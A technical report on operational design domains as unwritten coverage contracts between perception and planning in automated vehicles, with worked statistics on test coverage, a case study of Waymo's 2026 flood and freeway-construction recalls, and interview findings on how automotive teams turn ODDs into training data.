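# Operational design domains as implicit coverage contracts between perception and planning

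## What an operational design domain promises to a planner

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions, such as roads, weather, speed and time of day, for which engineers design an automated system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) traces the idea to automotive safety, and engineers now also write ODDs for aircraft and trains.

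The software in such a system usually has two main parts, perception and a planner. Perception, in most cases a neural network, turns camera images, radar returns and other sensor data into estimates of objects, lanes or position, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead or a lane edge to the left. The planner, or a controller in simpler systems, uses those estimates to choose a path, a speed or a control action. It has no other information about the road, so if perception misses the pedestrian, the planner computes a path as if the lane were empty.

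The usual definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. It defines an ODD as the conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

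Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a specification with three entries. The system may drive only on motorways, only where the rules bar pedestrians, and only up to 60 km/h. Each entry becomes an attribute, a relation and a value, and the whole becomes one formula:

road type = motorway, and pedestrian present = false, and speed < 60 km/h

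The ODD is then every combination of attribute values that makes the formula true. Translating the words into a formula changes the pedestrian entry from a rule about who may use the road to a condition on who is actually there. Under the formula, a driver who climbs out of a broken-down car puts the automated vehicle outside its ODD. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), a design note from a British innovation centre, warns that neither version follows reliably from the other and that an ODD may need both.

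An ODD describes intended use, and none of the three entries concerns cameras, training images or error rates. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from an association that standardises automotive development tools, distinguishes this intended use from real conditions, which will differ from it in most cases. This report likewise separates the specified domain, meaning the conditions that the written ODD includes, from the actual conditions, meaning those the system meets in operation, whether or not anyone specified them.

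### From contract to ODD

Engineers who assemble a large system from separately built parts can specify each part with an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the part will deliver if its inputs meet certain conditions. In *Pacti*, a tool for calculating with such contracts, Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) write a contract as a pair (A, G). A component fulfils it if the guarantee G holds in every environment that satisfies the assumption A. The paper compares the contract to a component's datasheet, which lists promises alongside requirements on temperature or input voltage. If the temperature leaves the stated range, the contract requires nothing of the component.

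Contracts become useful when one component feeds another. Suppose perception guarantees, in dry daylight, to report every pedestrian within 50 metres. The planner's contract assumes that every pedestrian within 50 metres appears in its input and that the road surface gives normal grip, and it guarantees to stop in time. Once an engineer connects the two, perception's guarantee satisfies the planner's assumption about pedestrians, but the assumptions of normal grip and dry daylight remain. In the notation of Incer and colleagues, the engineer looks for a condition A″ that, together with perception's assumption A and guarantee G, implies the planner's assumption A′. Here A″ is normal grip, so the combined system works in dry daylight with normal grip.

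*Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming* (2021) applies this to a car following another. The perception contract assumes that the leading car obeys ordinary kinematics and never reverses, and it guarantees position and speed measurements no more than one time step late. The contract for the controlled car assumes such noisy, delayed measurements and guarantees a minimum headway, so two teams could build the two parts independently.

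Learned perception seldom comes with such a contract. Machine-learning modules lack specifications, which makes their safety hard to analyze, according to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026). The paper uses perception contracts to fill this gap. These are bounds on perception error, as a function of the true state, within which the closed-loop system stays safe. The lack of specifications is partly deliberate. Engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot write a full specification and have to let the model learn from examples, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out.

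The people who design the planner have one document about conditions, the ODD, and their brief is to handle everything in it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the ODD as fixing the boundaries within which the system must work properly. ISO (2022), in a draft of its ODD standard, ISO 34503, describes it as the conditions within which the driving system can do its task safely. If no other document states where perception works, the designers come to read "inside the ODD" as "perception works here".

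That reading has some basis in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, where Hawkins explains that the limits of an ODD may come from the sensors or the perception algorithms. If cameras do poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, for example, the ODD should include detail about lighting. But the absence of a restriction doesn't show that perception works in a given condition, because it may mean only that nobody looked for a weakness there. Hawkins also warns that important conditions missing from the ODD may drop out of the safety assurance process altogether.

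"Implicit coverage contract" is a name for this reading of engineering practice, and the standards do not use the term. The contract assumes that actual conditions lie within the domain the ODD specifies. It guarantees that perception errors stay within what the planner can tolerate, although nobody has written this guarantee down.

It is harder to establish how often the contract between perception and planning goes unwritten. The closest evidence comes from *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025), which extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of systems that combine software with physical machinery. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up 8.5% of the labels assigned, compared with 53.8% for assumptions about models. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share for safety guarantees than for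 feasibility or performance guarantees, though one would hope for the reverse. Li and colleagues conclude that the connection between reliable perception and safety often stays implicit. However, they studied research papers, and a carmaker may well record the contract in an internal interface document.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) attempt an explicit version of this contract in *CUBICS*. They divide an ODD into situations such as "rain, high wind, night" and give each component a separate guarantee for each situation. They write that perception's guarantees could in principle serve as evidence for planning's assumptions, but they test only single components and leave that connection to future work.

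### Three inclusions and a response

A planner can safely rely on perception throughout an ODD if four conditions hold. This grouping is original to this report, though each condition has precedents in the literature.

- Actual conditions lie within the specified domain.
- The specified domain lies within the covered conditions, meaning those that the training and test data represent well enough to support a claim about performance.
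- The covered conditions lie within the adequate conditions, meaning those in which perception errors stay within what the planner can tolerate.
- The planner responds correctly to what it receives, including a warning that the vehicle is leaving its domain.

The three inclusions are sufficient but not necessary. On the road, the actual conditions only need to be adequate, and perception may work well in a kind of drizzle that appears in no dataset. But no instrument on the vehicle measures adequacy directly, since that would take a second perception system that is always right. Engineers therefore argue for adequacy from the specification and the data.

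**Coverage.** The amount of test data needed depends on the claim. To show with 95% confidence that perception misses fewer than 0.5% of objects in some condition, a test needs about 600 objects from that condition without a single miss. The objects must also be independent, so 600 frames of the same parked van don't suffice. Covering combinations of conditions requires far more data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes yield more than a million combinations, and an ODD that allows trucks, fog and night also allows a truck on a foggy night. Herd and colleagues' test set contained exactly one truck in those conditions, and the detector missed it.

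A dataset can also fit the wording of an ODD but differ from the data the system receives in operation. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) treats everything a dataset's sensors captured as that dataset's recorded ODD, and notes that a change of viewpoint may weaken perception trained on passenger-car data. "Urban, night, rain" would describe recordings from either viewpoint. More generally, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* finds that system-level ODD boundaries do not always match the data boundaries that matter to the learned component.

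**Adequacy.** A network may learn poorly even from plentiful data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the ODD from the model that a network forms of it, and separates gaps due to missing or faulty data from gaps due to poor learning. In its example, engineers choose the training settings with the best overall score, but the resulting network has not learned one traffic sign. Adequacy also depends on the planner. A detection that comes half a second late may be harmless at 30 km/h and fatal at 100 km/h, so a planner that drives faster can reduce the range of conditions in which the same perception system is adequate.

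The ISO draft gives the example of a system with a top speed of 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain, where speed is itself an ODD attribute. If perception correctly reports rain and the planner holds 70 km/h, the planner has taken the vehicle out of its ODD.

Different people can check these conditions, and at different times.

| Condition | Who can check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Actual conditions lie within the specified domain | The vehicle itself; during trials, a safety operator or dispatcher | Continuously, in operation |
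| The specified domain lies within the covered conditions | The data and perception teams, or an outside assessor with access to the dataset | Before release, and again after any change to the ODD or the data |
| The covered conditions lie within the adequate conditions | The perception test team, once the planning team has stated its tolerance | Before release; afterwards in part, from field data in which someone can establish the truth |
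| The planner responds correctly | The planning team and the regulator | Before release, in simulation and on test tracks; afterwards, from incidents |

The vehicle needs a domain monitor to check for itself, at runtime, whether it is inside its ODD or about to leave it. Connected Places Catapult observes that any such monitor also has a design specification and may miss an event outside it, so there is always some risk that the vehicle will leave its ODD unnoticed.

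Coverage and adequacy are mostly settled, well or badly, before the vehicle drives, and the results don't necessarily reach the people who write the planner. ASAM's concept paper lists estimating how complete the data are relative to the ODD as a job for data annotation engineers, separate from defining the ODD. A planning engineer who has only the finished ODD cannot tell whether anyone made that estimate.

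### What a missing entry means

Shakeri's three-entry specification has no entry for weather, so whether the vehicle may drive in fog depends on a convention for interpreting missing entries. Shakeri adopts what he calls the permissive assumption, under which the system may operate at all values of any attribute the specification leaves out. A specification without road types, for example, allows every type of road. By the same rule, the motorway system may drive in fog, snow and darkness.

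Under the opposite, restrictive convention, an ODD includes only the conditions it lists. ASAM's concept paper illustrates the difference with a blank ODD. The paper's sample ontology, the vocabulary of attributes an author can choose from, includes sunny, foggy, rainy and snowy weather. A blank ODD allows all of these under the permissive convention and none under the restrictive one.

Connected Places Catapult also considers features that are missing from the ontology as well. A restrictive ODD excludes such a feature, but a permissive ODD leaves its status undefined, and neither the planner's designers nor a regulator can determine it from the text. The organisation considers the restrictive reading the one consistent with J3016, since nobody is likely to have "specifically designed" a system for a feature they did not foresee. That seems right, but practice varies. *Formalizing Operational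 Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) chooses the restrictive reading. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) mixes the two for farm machines. It excludes any attribute the ODD doesn't mention, but includes all sub-attributes of a mentioned attribute unless the text excludes them.

The ISO draft has a similar rule that an ODD which includes a higher-level attribute must also include all its predefined sub-attributes. "Rainfall" therefore includes heavy rain, and if a system can handle only light rain, its ODD has to specify the limit, below 2.5 mm per hour. So a restrictive ODD can be permissive about sub-attributes, and a short entry commits perception to more conditions than a long one.

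ISO (2023) has since published the standard, and BSI's *PAS 1883* (2025) is a guide to applying it. ASAM's *OpenODD* (2025) provides a machine-readable format with rules for including and excluding conditions. Better formats remove ambiguity about what the specified domain contains, but they do not add images to the covered conditions.

Connected Places Catapult points out that if a standards committee adds a term to the ontology, an existing permissive ODD allows the new condition by default, so the specified domain grows without any new testing. A restrictive ODD excludes the new condition, so engineers who select tests by ODD will skip it, even if vehicles meet it on the road.

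### How an average hides fog

Take a permissive ODD with no entry for fog. In the test set, 1% of objects appear in fog. Perception misses 20% of those and 0.1% of all the others. The average miss rate is

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.2% + 0.099% = 0.299%

and the system passes a requirement of 0.5% comfortably. On a foggy morning, the planner nevertheless works with a miss rate of 20%, forty times the requirement, on a drive that the ODD permits.

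Perception would pass the test even if it missed 40% of objects in fog, because its average miss rate would still be 0.499%. The result also depends on how much of the test set is fog. If that share rose from 1% to 2.1%, the original system would fail.

A planner can often tolerate a single missed detection of a pedestrian, because perception may detect the pedestrian in the next camera frame. If misses were independent and occurred in 20% of frames, five in a row would occur in about one in 3,000 five-frame sequences. In fog, misses are not independent, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame is probably still there in the next.

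Which condition has failed here depends on the size of the test. With 100,000 objects, 1,000 are in fog and perception misses 200 of them, which places the true miss rate between roughly 17.5% and 22.5%. The data cover fog and show that perception in fog is inadequate, but the averaged requirement didn't require anyone to check fog separately. With 500 objects, five are in fog and perception misses perhaps one. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 70%, so the test doesn't cover fog adequately.

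The repairs also differ. A separate requirement for each condition would expose the problem before release. Removing fog from the ODD would protect the planner only if the vehicle could recognise fog and stop or hand over control. Driving more slowly in fog helps if perception detects objects late, but much less if it never detects them.

Herd and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images. They trained an object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, and measured its recall, the share of real objects that it finds. For people, recall over the whole validation set was 0.65, from 16,101 detections and 8,549 misses. It was almost the same in clear daytime. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people, from which their method, starting from a neutral prior, estimates a recall of 0.25. With so few people, the true recall might be anywhere from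 about 0.1 to 0.45, but that whole range is below the overall 0.65. When they weighted the recall in each situation by how often that situation occurred and combined the results, the expected recall was again 0.65, so the poor result in fog is visible only in the separate figures.

Performance figures for each condition are reliable only if the conditions are labelled correctly. Herd and colleagues also moved some of the clear-day results into the foggy category, as a faulty weather classifier might, and even a small share visibly raised the estimated performance in fog. A team with few foggy images and careless weather labels could break its results down by condition, as it should, and still wrongly conclude that its perception works in fog.

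## Waymo in 2026: a published domain, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs permits from two California agencies to carry paying passengers without a driver. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves its ODD, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approves its passenger safety plan. The paperwork is public, so outsiders can compare the conditions Waymo specified with those its vehicles later encountered on the road.

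The ODD appears in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*. Waymo filed the statement in January 2026 with an updated safety plan, which CPUC (2026) approved in August. The DMV had approved this version of the statement in November 2025. The wording outside the map has not changed since March 2025, so it predates all the events below.

| Attribute | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
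| Road type | All roads and areas accessible for ride-hailing and goods delivery, such as freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways | No exclusions |
| Speed | All speed limits | No exclusions |
| Weather | All rain, fog and "other conditions" | Driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time of day | All hours of day and night | No exclusions |
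| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California | Everywhere else |

Within the mapped area, Waymo excludes only widespread snow and ice from its operational design domain (ODD). The safety plan in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo's application to the CPUC, also uses snow and ice as the example of conditions outside the ODD. There is no entry for standing water, construction or lane closures.

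The permissive convention allows the vehicle to drive through standing water. The restrictive one probably does too, because "all rain" includes rain heavy enough to flood a road and "other conditions" includes nearly everything else. Waymo also lists snow and ice on the road surface under weather, so a reader would expect to find an exclusion for water on the road there too.

Construction is harder to classify. A coned-off lane is arguably not "accessible for ride-hailing" and so outside the ODD, but the open freeway lane next to it is inside. A vehicle in the open lane has to recognise the closure to stay out of the coned-off lane, so including freeways in the ODD commits perception to recognising closed lanes, even though the ODD doesn't mention them.

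Waymo also reserves the right to change what it calls operating parameters for some or all of its vehicles, for example at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo says a vehicle that meets conditions outside these parameters is designed to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping. The published ODD is therefore an outer limit, and the vehicles work within a narrower scope that Waymo can change from day to day and does not publish in detail. Waymo's planning engineers presumably know that scope and may have unpublished figures on perception.

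The statement gives no error rates and does not describe the training data. Its closest approach to a coverage claim is about geography. Waymo writes that its technology has proved "highly transferable to new environments" and that it completes a thorough validation before starting driverless operation in any new area. It makes no similar commitment for new kinds of road conditions in areas it already serves.

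### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. Waymo reported it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The vehicle detected "potentially untraversable" water, slowed down and drove on, but the water was impassable.

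Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. According to Waymo, the defect is that a vehicle on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

The California ODD did not apply to a trip in Texas, so strictly the event was neither inside nor outside the published domain. If the same wording had applied in Texas, the flood would have been inside it. The vehicle also seems to have been within its operating scope, since Waymo's remedy was to exclude more conditions from that scope.

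In the chain of inclusions, the flood incident was mainly a failure of response. Perception reported the water, but the planner slowed the vehicle when it should have stopped it. More training images of floods would not obviously have helped unless they had reduced the uncertainty in perception's estimate.

The word "potentially" does complicate this. Depth is hard to judge from the surface of the water, and a planner that stopped for every puddle would be a hazard of its own on a fast road, where the driver behind may not expect it. Suppose that flagged water is impassable with probability p, that entering impassable water does harm L, and that an unnecessary stop does harm S. Stopping is then the better choice when

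p × L > S

If L is 50 times S, the vehicle should stop whenever p exceeds 2%. If a sudden stop is more dangerous, so that L is only 10 times S, the threshold rises to 10%. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its planner weighs the two harms. Such a trade-off would fit a defect that appeared only on higher-speed roads, but the cause field in the filing is blank.

On this account, perception could have met its specification and the planner could have followed its rule, but nobody had decided what level of certainty in perception's output should make the planner stop. An explicit contract between the two would have had to state that level as a number.

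From the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes as an interim remedy to keep vehicles away from places and times with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. This did not change how the planner responds to water. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it. Waymo had therefore narrowed its actual scope of operation in April while its published California ODD still included all rain, as the clause on operating parameters allows.

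### Ramp closures in Phoenix and cones in the Bay Area

During the same weeks, Waymo vehicles also drove into closed sections of freeway. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, vehicles in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs, drove past them and entered pre-planned construction zones. An internal committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put in place measures that included improving how its vehicles recognise and respond to closures.

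On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area, some with people inside, drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a couple whose robotaxi accelerated through a construction zone that month with police in pursuit.

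The Phoenix events clearly involved a recognition failure, so perception did not give the planner what it needed. Waymo could also have put the planned closure on the map before the vehicle set out, so that the vehicle did not have to learn of it from a sign. Part of the later remedy was to identify planned zones better in advance.

For the Bay Area, Waymo says the system inappropriately prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These possible causes lie in different parts of the chain.

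Suppose perception had recognised the closed lane, and the planner entered it anyway to avoid a hazard it ranked as worse, such as a vehicle braking ahead. That would be a failure of response, as in the flood case. An empty closed lane may be a sensible escape route, but people work in construction zones, and a planner that treats the lane as free space does not account for them until perception detects each one.

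If the system did not recognise the zone, it may still have detected every cone. Cones on a freeway stand far enough apart for a car to pass between them, so a planner that receives only a list of objects would treat the gap as a usable path. The planner also needs the information that the row of cones closes the lane. A detector could therefore score perfectly on cones in a standard test and still be inadequate, because the test doesn't measure whether it reports the lane closure.

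Engineers with the recordings can separate the two causes by replaying each event in simulation and correcting the perception output by hand, so that the planner receives an accurate description of the closure. If the planner still drives between the cones, its ranking of hazards is at fault, but if it stays in its lane, recognition was the problem. For recognition failures, the engineers can then count how many closures of that kind the training and test data contained. Coverage was lacking if there were very few, while the network had learned badly from adequate data if there were plenty.

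Waymo has probably done something like this, but the filing doesn't include the results or describe the data. The filings do not show a coverage gap, though an outsider may suspect one because freeway construction is rare compared with ordinary driving and its layout changes from site to site.

The number of events is also a poor measure of how widespread the weakness was. Vehicles running much the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same row of cones, so seven entries at one closure would be closer to one independent failure than to seven. The chronology doesn't show whether the seven vehicles met the same closure.

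The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's first letter about it, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), described the restriction on freeway driving as a modified scope of operations, much as the agency had done for the flood. This time a software remedy followed quickly. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June.

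The software addressed both suspected causes. It improved the recognition of freeway construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made a vehicle slow down when it detected that it might be in such a zone, which does not help if the vehicle does not detect that possibility. The software also improved the vehicle's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Separately, Waymo gave its remote staff more ability to assist a vehicle that had entered one.

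The June filing also shows that the published ODD can exceed what the vehicles can do. The recall covered only the fifth-generation system, because vehicles outside the recall could not drive on freeways without a driver. Yet the California ODD includes freeways for both Waymo models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai, which carries the sixth-generation system. The listing therefore did not guarantee that the Ojai's perception was ready for freeways, and Ojais broke no rule by staying on city streets.

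### More entries after the software fix

The problem continued after the June update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for a new recall list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo had issued another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins. The three vehicles on 9 November entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed, which KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* locates on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

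The next day, by Rivers' account, a Waymo vehicle tried to overtake police who were creating a rolling roadblock, or traffic break, in which patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The robotaxi moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from California freeways starting 11 November. A spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of repeated entries into active construction zones. He added that these entries came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the events of 18 May. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. The order will remain in force until Waymo demonstrates effective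 corrective action.

On 17 November, Waymo stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country as well. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) counts this halt as the second of the year in California. Including the restriction after the Phoenix events in April, Waymo limited its freeway driving three times in 2026.

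Two days later, the company filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles of both generations. This suggests that the sixth-generation vehicles had begun to use freeways since June. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall, and the vehicles stay off freeways in the meantime. CarScoops, which published Rivers' article, still described the remedy as unfinished on 30 November.

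The California entries before 11 November all began on freeways, and at times and speeds, that the written ODD included. A domain monitor that compared actual conditions with the published ODD would therefore not have raised an alarm. The actual conditions were within the specified domain, and the failure occurred later in the chain.

It is less clear whether the fault lies in perception or planning. Wilkins quotes it as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that recognition is at least part of the problem. The June update was meant to improve recognition. If Waymo's engineers based it mainly on the closures of April and May, the October closures may have differed from those in layout, lighting or markings. That would be a coverage gap, which the recurrence makes more plausible than it was in June. But a planner that still ranked other hazards too high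 would also send cars into closed lanes, and Waymo has published nothing that would distinguish between the two explanations.

People outside the company also cannot tell whether the June update helped. The filings list 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The number of recalled vehicles was about 16% larger in November, and restrictions had reduced freeway driving during part of the spring. The vehicles may have passed many more closures in autumn, in which case the rate of entries per closure fell. The two counts are hardly comparable without the number of closures passed, or at least the freeway mileage.

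On the same day as 26E086, Waymo filed a separate recall about police and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a vehicle had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A report that no officer was visible would have been correct for those frames, but the planner also needed a record that an officer had given an instruction a few seconds earlier and had not withdrawn it. As with the cones, perception can report visible objects accurately and still not supply what the planner needs. Waymo had completed the update for this fault on 6 November.

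#### Waymo's reply and its safety record

Waymo told Reuters that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the 11 autumn entries were independent and none led to a collision, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. The evidence is even weaker if several entries happened at the same closure.

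Waymo also points to its overall record, saying its involvement in serious crashes is 95% below that of human drivers. Rivers repeats this figure, and a company spokesperson told Gizmodo that the data confirm Waymo is making roads safer. In its January letter to the CPUC, Waymo wrote that its vehicles had fewer crashes with injuries or airbag deployments than its benchmarks for human drivers. It said this comparison was for surface streets, which exclude freeways, so the January figures have little bearing on freeway construction.

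Waymo can have a much better average record than human drivers and still handle closed freeway lanes badly. It provided more than 450,000 paid trips a week in January, so 11 entries in 40 days would scarcely change its average crash rate, even if some had ended in collisions. The fog example in the previous section showed the same effect on a smaller scale. A regulator deciding whether Waymo should operate at all would give the average most weight. The DMV had to decide about freeways, and the entries were more informative for that decision.

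Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier software update failed to prevent Waymo vehicles from passing stopped school buses, since most of the violations came after the update. Federal investigators are also looking into a January collision in which a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

In each of these freeway and flood cases, Waymo's immediate remedy was to stop driving in certain conditions, which it could do without knowing the cause. If the specified domain is larger than the covered conditions, the company can either collect more data or shrink the domain, and it can shrink the domain in a day. Shrinking the domain also protects against a planner that responds badly, because the planner no longer has to respond to the excluded conditions.

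Excluding a condition from the ODD works only if the vehicle, or the people who dispatch it, can recognise or predict that condition. An ODD that excluded closed freeway lanes would not have helped in May if the vehicles failed to recognise the closures.

Waymo therefore excluded freeways altogether. Freeways are mapped and fixed, so the routing software can avoid them before a trip begins, without using perception. The exclusion covers every closed freeway lane, but Waymo also gives up a large number of ordinary freeway trips to avoid a small number of closures. Many of those trips presumably move to city streets, which also have roadworks, though traffic there is usually slower.

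Flooding has no such clear boundary, so Waymo has to infer the risk from the weather and from what it knows about places that flood. A forecast can be too cautious and deny passengers service on roads that stay dry, or it can miss a flood and let a vehicle reach the water with the same planner as before.

Suppose, using two invented figures, that one trip in 100,000 would meet an impassable flood on a fast road, and that the weather controls and maps prevent 90% of those encounters. At 450,000 trips a week, they would reduce encounters from 4.5 a week to 0.45, or about one every two weeks. That is a large improvement for an interim measure, but the planner would still need to be able to stop for the remaining floods, so NHTSA's insistence on a final remedy makes sense.

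Road agencies plan many construction zones in advance, and Waymo can remove those from its routes if the schedules are accurate and reach the vehicles in time. Emergency repairs, crashes and police traffic breaks are not scheduled, so Waymo's vehicles must either recognise these closures on the spot or avoid the whole class of road where they would be most dangerous.

A company can easily apply an exclusion before a trip starts, but a vehicle already on the road when heavy rain begins needs enough warning to leave it. Restricting the domain automatically while driving is harder than closing a road on a map.

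Narrowing the domain also slows collection of the evidence needed to widen it again. Driverless vehicles that stay off freeways record no freeway closures, so new examples have to come from vehicles with human drivers, from test tracks or from simulation. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles enter fewer than one in 100 of the closed lanes they pass, Waymo would need them to pass about 300 different closures without entering any.

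## Automotive perception teams: how a written domain becomes a training set

Waymo's public filings don't describe its training data, so evidence on how perception teams turn an ODD into a dataset has to come from elsewhere. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn et al., 2023) draws on interviews with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry, including product owners, safety and test engineers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah et al., 2023), a companion paper on the same interviews, describes the companies as three international carmakers, a supplier and a firm that annotates images.

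The researchers held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022. They analysed the transcripts by thematic coding, attaching short labels to passages and grouping the labels into themes. They began with labels drawn from their questions and added others as they read. At least three researchers coded each transcript, and a new group reviewed the coding. Few new labels appeared after the fifth interview. The researchers then presented the findings at an industry workshop. Habibullah and colleagues report roughly 20 attendees, many of them interviewees, while the companion paper reports 25, only five of them interviewees. If the second count is right, the workshop was a more independent check of the findings.

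The study shows which problems engineers raise, but not how common those problems are. ODDs came up in all seven interviews, and 12 of the 19 participants discussed them. But the interviewers used a diagram connecting data collection to the quality of the finished driving function, which would have prompted talk about data anyway. Nobody inspected the companies' datasets.

### What the engineers said

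Participants wanted the ODD in the requirements specification because it determines what perception has to detect. A motorway, for example, has different moving objects from a city street. But the ODD is often unfinished when data collection begins. One interviewee in the companion paper described a loop in which engineers find conditions that trigger failures and add limitations to the ODD until the remaining failures are acceptable.

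That loop works only if the findings reach whoever writes the ODD. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 people, seven of them at two suppliers, and heard that such feedback was often missing. Developers were too little involved in defining the operating conditions, and teams did not always record their assumptions as assumptions.

To find missing data, a team can sort its camera recordings by the conditions described in the ODD and see which conditions have few images. A participant in the 2023 study said that if the model does badly at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from those conditions. Since no team can record every context, the participants wanted sampling that efficiently covers the most common ones.

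Animals are harder to collect. The same participant explained that engineers have to search the recordings for frames with animals and send them to annotators. If they search with their own detector, they will mostly find animals that it already recognises. Another interviewee's team selected images on which the model was uncertain, but this would miss an animal that the model confidently mistakes for a bush.

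A third participant asked how a team could tell whether it had covered "enough variety of children" as well as enough children. The companion paper reports that engineers had no agreed measure of variety. The aviation projects in the next section try to fill this gap with numerical measures.

### "Light rain, daytime, urban road"

If an ODD includes "light rain, daytime, urban road", the perception team first has to turn the phrase into attributes with defined values. ISO's draft limit of 2.5 mm per hour defines how much rain counts as light, but it doesn't cover drops on the lens, spray from a lorry or reflections on wet asphalt. These may affect a camera more than the falling rain does, and the reflections remain after the rain stops.

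**Attributes can be too coarse.** *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine et al., 2020), a guideline by engineers from rail, aerospace and car companies, gives an example list for railway cameras with three levels of rain (strong, low and none). A team could fill the "low" category with drizzle on dry roads and consider it done. The list is more detailed about light, with three phases of the sun, three directions of the sun relative to the train, two levels of ambient light and three of light gradient. With rain and location fixed, these give 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations within one ODD phrase, though some will rarely occur under rain clouds.

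A dataset may cover each attribute of a domain but not every combination of them. A fleet might record light rain on motorways by day, city streets in the rain at night, and city streets on dry days. A table with one row per attribute would show plenty of light rain, daytime and urban driving, although the dataset contains no example of all three together.

**Rare objects may be missing from ordinary conditions.** Suppose, using invented rates, that a team records 1,000 hours of daytime city driving, 5% of it in light rain, and that a dog runs into the road once every 100 hours on average. There is a 61% chance that the 50 hours of light rain contain no dogs running into the road. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one in light rain, the team would need about 300 hours of light rain, or 6,000 hours of driving. A coverage table would show 50 hours of light rain whether or not they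 included a dog.

**Labels may not record the attribute.** Annotators usually mark objects because the detector has to learn to find them. *Towards Safer Cities* finds that driving datasets rarely include exact weather labels and at best give a general indication. A team can look up the weather afterwards using the time and place of each recording, but the archive the paper uses relies on meteorological models, which may miss a local shower.

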